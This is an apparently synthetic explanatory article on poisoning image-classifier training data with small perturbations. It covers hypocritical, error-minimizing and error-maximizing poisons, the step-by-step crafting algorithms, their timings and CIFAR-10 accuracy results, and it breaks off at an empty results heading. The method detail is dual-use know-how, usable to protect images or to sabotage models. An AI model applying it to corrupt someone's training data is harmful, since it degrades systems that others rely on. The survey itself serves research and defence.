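# Hypocritical perturbations: training-data poisons that lower a pretrained model's error

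## Poisoning a training set with small image changes

An image classifier is a program that learns from labeled images to identify what a new image shows. Data poisoning is tampering with the training images to change what the classifier learns. One kind of poison, called a hypocritical perturbation, is a small change to a correctly labeled training image that makes a fixed, already trained classifier more confident in the correct label. If someone changes every image in a training set this way, a new classifier trained on that set does worse on unaltered images.

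Hypocritical perturbations belong to a wider family called availability attacks, which change training data to lower accuracy on ordinary test data. An availability attack that leaves all the labels correct is also called a "delusive attack".

### Sabotage and protection

The word "delusive" comes from research on computer worms. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song studied programs that build a filter for worm traffic from captured samples. One method in a system named Polygraph looked for byte strings common to all captured samples. A worm's author could exploit this by adding useless strings to early copies, waiting until the strings entered the filter, and leaving them out of later copies, which the filter would then let through. The attack worked even though every captured sample was correctly labeled as a worm. Newsome and colleagues calculated that it could let a worm reach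 33% of vulnerable machines when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%.

Sabotage was still the stated worry when researchers applied the idea to image classifiers. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out that companies scrape training data from websites and users they have no reason to trust. They cite a survey of 28 organizations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. The only case they name is an accusation that the antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competing products. The firm denied it, and Tao and colleagues treat it as a false rumor.

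The other use is defensive. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, imagined an organization that agrees to release internal data for peer assessment but does not want the recipients to build a good model from it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, considered individuals who might alter a selfie before posting it so that a face recognition company gains nothing by scraping it. Papers now usually present the technique as protection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, discuss it in the context of lawsuits that artists and publishers have brought over images scraped for training, such as Getty Images' case against Stability AI. They also find little evidence that these protections work outside controlled benchmarks. A scraper can choose a countermeasure after the images are released, when the owner can no longer change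 the perturbation.

The two uses rely on the same mathematics. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, say that only intent separates them and warn that firms could turn the same tools against competitors. Intent can also be mixed. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, suggest that a social media company could perturb its users' photos both to protect their privacy and to keep rivals from training on them.

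### Two ways to use a gradient

A classifier takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. These probabilities depend on the classifier's weights θ, often millions of adjustable numbers. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on image x when the correct label is y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

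Normal training means lowering the average loss on the training data as given. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∇θL, shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, and training repeatedly steps the other way:

θ ← θ − α · ∇θL(θ, x, y)

Here α is a small step size. The images stay fixed and the weights move.

The loss depends on the pixels too, so one can also freeze the weights and move the image. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇xL, shows which pixels to brighten or darken. The step

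x ← x + α · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y))

raises the loss, and enough such steps usually produce an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier gets wrong. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the step is gradient descent on the input, and the correct label becomes more probable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version standard under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. After each step the algorithm clips the image back into a permitted region around the original.

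### How small is small

The budget, written ε, limits how much each image can change. Most experiments measure the change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. Digital images usually store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which programs rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every color value rise or fall by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. Huang and colleagues treat noise of this size as imperceptible, and Fowl and colleagues describe it as standard for both adversarial examples and poisons.

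The ℓ2 norm instead limits the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every value. The main test bed in this research is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and holds 3,072 color values. Tao and colleagues often use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows a change of a little over 2/255 in each value if the perturbation is spread evenly. The same budget could also move a single value by half its range. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so results under the two budgets are not directly comparable.

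### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was invented to make classifiers withstand adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Suppose the current weights assign the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photo of a cat. The inner step runs PGD on the photo and finds a permitted change that lowers the probability to, say, 0.2. The outer step then adjusts the weights to raise that probability for the altered photo. The weights will have changed by the next time the algorithm uses the photo, so it computes a new perturbation against them. The ε in this formula is the defense budget, and whoever trains the model chooses it.

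Researchers usually measure the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker perturbs them within a stated limit. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the test images are unperturbed. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attack.

Training on a poisoned dataset and adversarial training both fit a model to perturbed images. Fowl and colleagues explain that a poisoner's perturbations stay fixed, so normal training only has to fit one altered version of each image. Adversarial training keeps updating the perturbations, which pushes the model to classify correctly any version of each image within the perturbation budget.

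### Non-robust features

Researchers still debate why such faint changes can matter so much. Most of the poisoning literature builds on the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second condition because a small perturbation can reverse its agreement with the label.

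A toy model used by Tao and colleagues shows how small changes can mislead a classifier. Suppose each input consists of one strong measurement, which averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 40,000 faint ones, which average only +0.01 and −0.01. All carry random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The strong measurement alone picks the right class 84% of the time. A single faint one is barely better than chance, but averaging all 40,000 cancels most of the noise and gives the right class about 98% of the time. If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.02 against the correct class, the strong one barely changes. The faint ones now average 0.01 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that relies on them is wrong about 98% of the time.

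Ilyas and colleagues looked for the same thing in real images. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture until a normally trained classifier assigned it to another class, then changed its label to that class. A person would say that every label in the new dataset is wrong. New classifiers trained on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set when the wrong classes were random. They reached 43.7% when each class always turned into the same wrong class, which made the visible features consistently predict the wrong class. Training on the original data gave 95.3% and guessing gives 10%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

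This is good evidence that non-robust features exist and that normal training picks them up. It does not show that they account for all adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that it does. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and use no feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

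A poisoner needs only the narrower finding. A perturbation within a budget of 8/255 cannot make a dog look like a cat to a person, but it can change much of what a normally trained classifier relies on. The finding also suggests why adversarial training might help against poisons, since it penalizes a model for relying on anything a small perturbation can reverse.

### The poisoner's game

Tao and colleagues, following Feng, Cai and Zhou, set out the contest between poisoner and trainer as a sequence of moves:

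1. The poisoner receives a clean, correctly labeled training set.
2. The poisoner adds a perturbation δᵢ to each image xᵢ, no larger than the attack budget ε, and leaves the label yᵢ alone.
3. Someone else trains a new model, the victim model, on the result.
4. Clean test images decide the outcome. The lower the clean accuracy, the better for the poisoner.

In Fowl and colleagues' version, the poisoner does not know the victim model's architecture, starting weights or training routine, and the victim model is trained from scratch. That last assumption holds less often now that many people start from a pretrained model, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) criticizes recent methods for still concentrating on training from scratch.

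The poisoner can usually perturb the whole training set. This assumption is generous compared with older poisoning research, which studied how much harm a few bad samples could do, but it fits a company that releases its own data. It fits a private person less well, so Huang and colleagues assume that the protector controls only part of the data and cannot change it after release. They also distinguish perturbations computed for each image from class-wise perturbations, where all images of a class share one pattern.

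Checking the labels does not protect against this poisoning, because the labels are correct. If the poisoner has altered every image, removing the altered ones would leave nothing to train on.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a variant of the same game called a stability attack. The trainer uses adversarial training, and the poisoner tries to lower the victim model's robust accuracy.

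### The bilevel goal and its shortcuts

Written out in full, the poisoner's problem in the ordinary game is

maximize over δ the average over clean images (x, y) of L(θ\*(δ), x, y)

where θ\*(δ) minimizes over θ the sum over i of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

The second line is the victim model's training, which produces the weights θ\* that best fit the poisoned images. The first line is the search for the perturbations whose resulting weights perform worst on clean images. The problem is called bilevel because one optimization is nested inside another.

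The poisoner can solve the inner problem exactly for simple classifiers such as support vector machines, but Fowl and colleagues call the direct approach intractable for deep networks. To learn how a small change in one training pixel affects the final test loss, the poisoner would have to run the entire training procedure, keep track of every weight update, and propagate the gradient back through all of them. The whole process would have to be repeated for each step on the perturbations. An ordinary CIFAR-10 run of 60 passes through the data, in batches of 128 images, involves more than 23,000 weight updates.

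In one approximation, Feng and colleagues trained a second network to generate the noise, using a simulated victim model that they retrained from random weights up to 500 times. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.032, about 8/255, their poison cut the clean accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 77.28% to 28.77%. The attack is therefore feasible against deep networks, but it is slow. When Tao and colleagues timed it on CIFAR-10, it took 7,412 minutes, a little over five days.

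Faster methods drop the clean test loss from the calculation altogether. They compute each perturbation from the loss of a stand-in, the crafting model, and leave it to experiment whether the result harms a victim model. Three of them matter here:

- Error-minimizing noise, from Huang and colleagues, lowers the loss of a crafting model that is itself trained in alternation with the noise.
- Hypocritical perturbations, from Tao and colleagues, lower the loss of a crafting model that has finished training and stays fixed.
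- Error-maximizing perturbations, which Fowl and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both tested in 2021, are adversarial examples used as training data: they push a fixed, pretrained crafting model toward a wrong label, while the image keeps its correct one.

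## How a hypocritical perturbation is made

Researchers first studied hypocritical perturbations as a way of tampering with test data. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) considered a developer who measures a classifier's accuracy on a set of images before putting it into use, and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. A "false friend", their term for someone who wants a bad classifier to pass, can perturb those images so that the classifier labels them correctly. In one of their examples, a false friend posing as a road cleaner alters a stop sign on the route where self-driving cars must qualify for a permit.

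### The false friend at test time

Take a classifier f and an image x with the correct label y, and suppose that f gets the image wrong, so f(x) ≠ y. A hypocritical example is an altered image x′ for which

f(x′) = y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A hypocritical perturbation changes an input x that the model f misclassifies into an input x′ that it classifies correctly, so f(x) ≠ y and f(x′) = y, where y is the correct label. An adversarial perturbation does the reverse. A prediction is either right or wrong, which gives no useful gradient, so Tao and colleagues instead use projected gradient descent (PGD) to lower the cross-entropy loss on the correct label.

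The method hides nearly any flaw in a classifier, so high accuracy on the perturbed images is almost no evidence of what the classifier has learned. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) rose from 94.4% to 100%. Another ResNet-18, trained on data with 90% noisy labels, rose from 9.8% to 100%. Even a small untrained network with random weights went from 8.56% to 99.56%.

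Adversarial training helps only partly. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 got 84.08% of clean test images right and 96.92% of perturbed ones, so the false friend could hide about four fifths of the model's mistakes. In *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) showed that a false friend can also fake robustness. Their method alternates between finding the change that a tester would use to break the prediction and adjusting the image to withstand that change. A model with a true robust accuracy of 51.72% scored 78.58% on ordinary hypocritical examples and 82.81% on these "two-faced" ones.

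One of the flawed classifiers in the 2020 paper had been trained on data poisoned with error-maximizing perturbations. It classified only 11.13% of clean test images correctly, but 100% after the false friend had perturbed them. A developer would normally notice such an availability attack as soon as the new model did badly on test data. Tao and colleagues point out that a false friend could remove this warning.

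### From test images to training images

In 2021 Tao and colleagues applied the same kind of perturbation to a training set, in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. The poisoner trains a crafting model on the clean data, freezes its weights θ, and looks for a perturbation p for each image:

minimize over p the loss L(θ, x + p, y), with ‖p‖ ≤ ε

The test-time definition covers only images that the classifier gets wrong. A well-trained classifier gets most of its training images right, so that definition would leave most of the training set untouched. The training-time objective applies to every image, so even if the crafting model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the perturbation may raise it to 0.99999.

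Because θ stays fixed, the best perturbation for one image does not depend on how the poisoner changes the others, so each can be computed separately.

Tao and colleagues reasoned that the perturbations would put helpful features into every training image, while those features would be relatively sparse in clean images. A victim model that relied on them too heavily might then do badly on clean test data.

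### The algorithm

For a training set of images x with labels y, the procedure is:

1. Train the crafting model on the clean images in the normal way, then freeze its weights.
2. Take one image and start with p = 0, or with a small random perturbation.
3. Compute the gradient g = ∇xL(θ, x + p, y).
4. Step downhill by a fixed length α. For an ℓ∞ budget the usual step is p ← p − α · sign(g). For an ℓ2 budget it is p ← p − α · g/‖g‖₂.
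5. Project p back into the budget. For ℓ∞, this means cutting off any entry above ε or below −ε. For ℓ2, it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε if it has become longer.
6. Clip x + p so that every color value lies between 0 and 1, which keeps it a valid image.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 a set number of times, then save the altered image with its original label y.

The clipping in step 6 cannot make the perturbation exceed its budget. The original image's color values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping the altered image to that range can only move it closer to the original.

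The fixed step length in step 4 matters more here than for adversarial examples. As the probability of the correct label approaches 1, the gradient of the loss shrinks toward zero, so a step proportional to the gradient would soon barely move the image. With the sign or the normalized gradient, the direction comes from g and the length is always α.

In their 2021 experiments, Tao and colleagues took 100 steps of length ε/5, which is 0.1 for their ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Five steps in the same direction are enough to reach the edge of the budget, so most of the 100 steps refine the direction. The crafting model in their main CIFAR-10 experiments was a VGG-16, an older 16-layer design. In 2022 Tao and colleagues again took 100 steps, each of 0.8/255 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but they used a crafting model that was slightly robust after a little adversarial training.

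### Changing the target label

Error-maximizing perturbations come from almost the same calculation. The poisoner picks a wrong label t for the image and solves

minimize over p the loss L(θ, x + p, t), with ‖p‖ ≤ ε

This objective differs from the hypocritical one only in using t in place of y. In code, the poisoner passes a different label to the loss function and keeps the same steps, projection and clipping. A hypocritical perturbation makes a photo of a hen look more like a hen to the crafting model. An error-maximizing perturbation might make it look like an ostrich (Fowl and colleagues use this pairing as an example), but the photo is still labeled "hen".

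A fixed rule sets t, so all hens move toward the same wrong class. Fowl and colleagues write the rule as a permutation g of the labels, with t = g(y), and require that no class map to itself. A hypocritical perturbation maps every class to itself, which their requirement excludes.

The construction closely resembles the relabeled dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, except that the poisoner keeps the original label, so the new features don't match the label.

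An untargeted version maximizes L(θ, x + p, y), which pushes the image toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Fowl and colleagues used both versions, with 250 steps of PGD. They found that untargeted perturbations can concentrate in relatively few classes, which a fixed rule prevents.

The same perturbation budget may work better for one target label than for another. In the test-time experiments, Tao and colleagues took images that adversarially trained models misclassified and perturbed them to try to make the models predict each possible class. They succeeded much more often with the true class than with a chosen wrong one, especially on datasets with 100 or 200 classes.

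### A linear example

For a linear classifier, one can solve the hypocritical objective by hand. Let there be two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let the classifier compute a score w · x, where w holds one weight for each feature. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The two-class form of cross-entropy is the logistic loss:

L = log(1 + exp(−y · (w · x)))

This loss falls whenever y · (w · x) rises. Adding a perturbation p changes that quantity to

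y · (w · x) + y · (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

The poisoner controls only the second part. Under an ℓ∞ budget each pᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so each product can be made as large as possible separately. If y · wᵢ is positive, the best choice is pᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is pᵢ = −ε. Together these give

p = yε · sign(w)

Tao and colleagues (2022) give this solution. It moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the correct label. For an image of class +1, features with positive weights go up and features with negative weights go down. This raises y · (w · x) by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

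The toy model from the previous section, with its one strong measurement and 40,000 faint ones, shows where this increase comes from. The best classifier for this data gives the strong measurement a weight of 1 and each faint one a weight of 0.01. Take an input of class +1 whose measurements all equal their averages, and let ε be 0.02:

| | Strong measurement | Each faint measurement | Score | Loss |
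|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.01 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.0067 |
| Hypocritical | 1.02 | 0.03 | 1.02 + 12 = 13.02 | 0.000002 |
| Error-maximizing | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.98 − 4 = −3.02 | 3.07 |

The hypocritical perturbation raises the score by 8.02, of which 8 comes from the faint measurements, the non-robust features of this model. It increases the strong measurement by 2% and triples each faint one. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the error-maximizing perturbation is the same vector with its sign reversed, and it also acts almost entirely through the faint measurements.

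The algorithm finds the same answer. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to x points along −y · w however confident the classifier is, so each signed step adds α · y · sign(w). After five steps of ε/5, the perturbation reaches yε · sign(w), and the projection keeps it there in later steps.

### One pattern for each class

The linear solution depends on the image only through its label. All images of class +1 get one pattern, and all images of class −1 get its negative. Deep networks are not linear, and their gradients differ from image to image, so the algorithm normally gives each image a perturbation of its own. The poisoner can still insist on a shared one. For each class k, Tao and colleagues look for a single pattern ξₖ:

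minimize over ξₖ the average over images x of L(θ, x + ξₖ, k), with ‖ξₖ‖ ≤ ε

The steps are as before, except that the gradient is averaged over many images. In the paper's formula, the average runs over the whole dataset, so ξₖ pushes images of any class toward k. The class-wise hypocritical poison adds ξᵧ to every image with label y. The class-wise error-maximizing poison adds ξₜ, the pattern of the chosen wrong class, so both poisons can use the same set of patterns. For CIFAR-10, the poisoner needs ten patterns instead of the 50,000 required by the per-image method.

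A shared pattern cannot adapt to individual images, so it can lower the crafting model's loss at most as much as separate perturbations can. Yet the shared pattern did far more damage to victim models in the 2021 tests. The drop in the crafting model's loss is evidently a poor guide to how much harm a poison will do. Tao and colleagues suggest that a new model easily learns a feature that recurs in every image of a class.

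Giving each class a random pattern, which requires no crafting model, was also surprisingly effective against several kinds of network, although it failed against DenseNet-121. Some of the damage from class-wise hypocritical perturbations may therefore come from repeating the same pattern throughout a class, and have little to do with which features the pattern strengthens.

### What the poisoner needs

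To make hypocritical perturbations, the poisoner needs the clean images, their correct labels and one trained classifier. The poisoner also needs full access to the classifier's weights, because the gradients pass through them. A poisoner who trained the classifier already has this access, but an existing model can also be used. Fowl and colleagues used an existing face recognition model as the crafting model for their poisoned face photos, although their perturbations were error-maximizing.

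In Tao and colleagues' experiments with false friends at test time, the attacker had access to the model under test and computed the perturbations after its training had finished. A poisoner cannot do this because the victim model does not exist yet, so the perturbations have to work on a network other than the one they were made for. Tao and colleagues checked this by using the poisons made with their VGG-16 to train four other networks, including a ResNet-50, and found that the poisons generally worked on those too.

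## What is saved by not retraining the crafting model

Hypocritical perturbations need only a frozen crafting model, while the error-minimizing noise of Huang and colleagues requires a model that is trained along with the noise. Freezing the model simplifies the calculation. It also makes crafting about 40 to 190 times faster than two more elaborate methods, but little or no faster than plain error-minimizing noise.

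### Training the model and the noise together

Huang and colleagues wrote their goal as two nested minimizations of one loss:

minimize over θ the average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The inner step changes the image to make the correct label more probable, and the outer step changes the weights to the same end. For per-image noise on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the procedure is:

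1. Start with an untrained ResNet-18 and some initial noise for each image.
2. Train the network for 10 weight updates on images with their current noise added.
3. Hold the weights still and run 20 PGD steps of length ε/10 on every training image, starting from its current noise, to lower the loss on the correct label.
4. Measure the network's error on the perturbed training images. If it is below 1%, stop and save the images with their original labels. Otherwise go back to step 2.

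Step 3 is the hypocritical calculation, done on a temporarily frozen model. The main difference is that this model has trained only briefly, and on images with the noise added instead of clean ones.

The crafting model's training must be very brief. Each round of step 3 computes 20 gradients per image, which is about as much work as 20 passes of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes roughly 60% of the computation of their standard 60-pass training run, so there is room for only a few rounds. At 10 weight updates per round, the crafting model stops well short of one full pass through the data, which takes 391 updates in batches of 128. The error can fall below 1% so early because most of the reduction comes from changing the images. As the false-friend experiments showed, PGD alone can make even an untrained network classify nearly every image correctly.

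Class-wise noise takes even less compute, about 10% of a training run. The algorithm takes a single step per image, accumulates the steps into one pattern for each class, uses only a fifth of the training data and stops once the error is below 10%. The exact schedule does not seem critical. Huang and colleagues also tried a different optimizer, with 200 noise steps after every 100 weight updates, and the noise was only slightly less effective.

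### Why retraining might matter

Huang and colleagues explain the effect by saying that an image with a loss near zero leaves the model with "nothing" to learn. Cross-entropy loss gives this explanation some support, because its gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct label. The gradient for an image with p = 0.99 is therefore about a hundredth the size of the gradient for one with p near 0.

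The noise lowers the crafting model's loss, but a victim model starts from different random weights. To protect the images, the noise has to lower a new network's loss soon after its training begins. Retraining could plausibly help because the crafting model is then early in its training and learning from noisy images, as the victim will be, so the noise fits features that such a network learns early. A model that has finished training on clean images relies on features that a victim trained on poisoned images may never learn.

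This explanation still lacks a direct test, which would compare frozen and retrained crafting models with the same architecture, budget and number of PGD steps. Huang and colleagues did not include a frozen version of their noise. In 2022 Tao and colleagues trained victims on both poisons, and clean accuracy was 75.92% with hypocritical perturbations and 22.72% with error-minimizing noise. But they made their crafting model slightly robust in order to attack adversarial training, so the lack of retraining may not be the only cause of the gap.

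Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. They trained ResNet-18 victims on several poisons and, after each pass through the data, compared the gradient on clean images with the gradient on the same images with the poison added. A cosine similarity of 1 between them means both push the weights in the same direction. A value near 0 means a small training step on the poisoned images barely changes the loss on clean ones.

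With error-minimizing noise, the similarity was −0.12 after the first pass. With error-maximizing perturbations from a frozen model, it stayed above 0.93 for three passes and dropped to 0.06 after the fourth. Error-minimizing noise thus diverted the victim sooner, as the explanation predicts. But a robust variant of the noise, whose crafting model is also retrained, still had a similarity of 0.87 after two passes. Liu and colleagues did not measure hypocritical perturbations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

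They also moved perturbations at random from one image to another to test what the victim models had learned. Models trained on images with error-minimizing noise still often predicted the label that belonged to the perturbation, so they had learned which noise goes with which label. Huang and colleagues had also named this as their aim, and it fits the "nothing to learn" account if that account refers only to the picture underneath the noise.

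### Robust error-minimizing noise

Adversarial training largely undoes error-minimizing noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, trace this to the training loss. The noise makes the loss low at one particular version of each image, but adversarial training searches the surrounding region for a version where the loss is high again. They therefore built that search into the crafting:

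minimize over θ the average of [ min over ‖δᵘ‖ ≤ ρᵤ of ( max over ‖δᵃ‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(θ, x + δᵘ + δᵃ, y) ) ]

Here δᵘ is the poison and ρᵤ is the attack budget. δᵃ is the perturbation a trainer would add in adversarial training, and ρₐ is the defense budget the poisoner expects. The innermost level maximizes the loss over δᵃ, the middle level minimizes that worst-case loss over δᵘ, and the outer level trains the crafting model on the result.

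The poison's budget ρᵤ needs to be larger than the simulated defense's budget ρₐ, as Fu and colleagues conclude. Otherwise, the inner search can always choose δᵃ = −δᵘ, which restores the clean image, so the maximum is at least the clean loss L(θ, x, y) for any poison.

They also found that ordinary data augmentation, meaning random changes such as crops and flips during training, easily defeated noise made with this formula. Their final version averages over random transformations t:

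minimize over θ the average of [ min over δᵘ of E over t of ( max over δᵃ of L(θ, t(x + δᵘ) + δᵃ, y) ) ]

The budgets are as before, and E denotes the average. For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw several random transformations and apply each to the poisoned images.
2. For each transformed version, run PGD uphill to find the worst δᵃ.
3. Hold those δᵃ fixed, average the gradients with respect to δᵘ, and take one step downhill.
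4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the poison has had its full number of steps.
5. Draw one more transformation, find the worst δᵃ for it, and update the crafting model's weights on the result.

Holding δᵃ fixed in step 3 is an approximation that avoids differentiating through the whole inner search, but the nested searches still multiply the work. If both searches take 10 steps and the algorithm draws five transformations each time, every batch needs 10 × 5 × 11 = 550 gradient computations for the poison, plus 11 for the weight update. Ordinary adversarial training with a 10-step search needs only the 11.

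When training ends, the poisoner runs the search for δᵘ once more against the finished crafting model and releases the result.

### The timings

In 2021 Tao and colleagues timed several poisons on CIFAR-10, using RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. The hypocritical poison took 38.5 minutes, with 25.9 for training the crafting model and 12.6 for computing the perturbations. DeepConfuse, the generator of Feng and colleagues, took five days, and all but 0.4 minutes of that was training.

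The error-maximizing poison also took 38.5 minutes to craft, since only the target label differs. Crafting time is therefore no reason to choose hypocritical perturbations over error-maximizing ones. Class-wise versions of either took 30.5 minutes, and random class-wise patterns took 0.1 minutes.

In 2022, Tao and colleagues compared hypocritical perturbations with robust error-minimizing noise. They needed 18.5 minutes to train their slightly robust crafting model and 17.3 to compute the perturbations, 35.8 in total. Fu and colleagues' code needed 1,252.4 minutes to train its crafting model and 98.1 to compute the noise, 1,350.5 in total, and the noise did similar damage when used as a stability attack. Most of the time saved came from giving the crafting model only 10 passes of ordinary adversarial training.

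Neither comparison included plain error-minimizing noise. Liu and colleagues timed it in 2026 on an RTX A6000, a newer card, but left out hypocritical perturbations. The table gives all the totals in minutes:

| Poison on CIFAR-10 | Crafting model | Tao and colleagues, 2021 | Tao and colleagues, 2022 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | Simulated victim, trained repeatedly | 7,411.9 | – | – |
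| Robust error-minimizing | Retrained, with an adversarial search | – | 1,350.5 | 908 |
| Error-maximizing | Frozen | 38.5 | – | 669 |
| Hypocritical | Frozen | 38.5 | 35.8 | – |
| Error-minimizing | Retrained | – | – | 27.5 |

Both columns include a time for robust error-minimizing noise, which allows a rough conversion between them. Liu and colleagues took about two thirds as long to craft it as Tao and colleagues did. If the same ratio held for the hypocritical poison, its 35.8 minutes would become about 24, close to the 27.5 for error-minimizing noise. This estimate is too rough to show which is faster.

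Huang and colleagues' own figure suggests the opposite. Their per-image noise takes 60% of the computing time needed to train a single classifier, and training a classifier is only the first stage of making a hypocritical poison from scratch. In the 2021 timings, making the whole hypocritical poison took about one and a half times as long as training its crafting model.

If the poisoner already has a suitable classifier, only the 12.6 minutes of perturbing remain, or about 15 milliseconds per image, and the poisoner can add new images later at the same rate. A poisoner could similarly keep the crafting model from an error-minimizing run and use it on new images.

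The error-maximizing row is a reason to treat all of these numbers cautiously. Both of its timings are for a frozen model, but one is 17 times the other, even though the slower run used what should be the faster card. Liu and colleagues followed Fowl and colleagues' recipe, which uses 250 PGD steps, while Tao and colleagues used 100, but that explains only a factor of 2.5. The rest presumably comes from differences in architecture and code. Using fewer steps to save time may also weaken the poison. When Huang and colleagues made per-image error-maximizing perturbations with 20 steps, victim models still learned well.

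Half an hour on one graphics card is not much of an obstacle for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. Computing time matters more with larger images. Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the data to save time when making per-image noise for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### A crafting model with a single layer

Liu and colleagues reduced the crafting time much further by replacing the deep crafting model with a linear classifier. Their method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), poisons CIFAR-10 in 40.53 seconds, while error-minimizing noise takes 1,650 seconds on the same hardware. The classifier has 30,720 weights, one per class for each of an image's 3,072 color values, and classifies only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

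The poisoner trains this classifier on clean images, freezes it, and then takes 30 signed gradient steps on each perturbation δ to minimize

0.9 · CE(f(δ), y) + 0.1 · KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

The first term is the classifier f's cross-entropy on the perturbation δ alone, which is small when δ looks like class y to f. The second measures how far f's prediction for x − δ is from uniform across the classes. The poisoner then releases x − δ with its correct label.

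Since δ looks like the correct class, subtracting it makes the image look less like that class to the crafting model, whereas a hypocritical perturbation makes it look more like that class. PIL also uses a frozen crafting model, but its effect is therefore closer to that of an error-maximizing poison. It shows that a tiny frozen model can produce a strong poison, so severe damage does not require retraining the crafting model. It does not show that a linear model would produce a strong hypocritical perturbation.

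Clean accuracy fell sharply on every network tested. A ResNet-18 dropped from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10, and from 66.00% to 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The other four networks ended between 14.05% and 20.32% on CIFAR-10. The first term of the objective caused nearly all of the drop. A ResNet-18 reached 13.12% with that term alone and 90.71% with only the second. Even training the linear classifier is optional, although it makes the poison more effective. When random rotations were added during the victim's training, accuracy was 27.99% if the classifier was left untrained and 18.15% if it was trained.

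One earlier method is faster than PIL. It draws a random pattern for each class from distributions that a linear model can easily tell apart, and Liu and colleagues ran it in 2.5 seconds. In their tests it left a ResNet-18 with 23.92% accuracy, close to the 24.82% left by error-minimizing noise.

Liu and colleagues suggest that poisons of this kind work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They tested this by attacking trained models with a single signed gradient step on each test image, reasoning that such a step harms nearly linear models most. When half the training images carried PIL perturbations, a step of 1/255 cut accuracy by 44.4 percentage points, compared with 28.0 for a model trained on clean images. Seven other poisons, including error-minimizing noise, increased the drop by 9.6 to 25.4 points. All eight poisons made the models easier to attack, but a model that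 relied more on non-robust features would also be easier to attack, whether or not it had become more linear.

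## How much clean accuracy a freshly trained model loses

Hypocritical perturbations computed separately for each image reduce clean accuracy much less than the other poisons do. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a new classifier trained on them gets 61% to 76% of clean test images right. Accuracy is 20% to 23% with error-minimizing noise and 6% to 16% with error-maximizing perturbations. When every image of a class gets the same pattern, hypocritical perturbations do about as much damage as the other poisons.

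### Results on CIFAR-10

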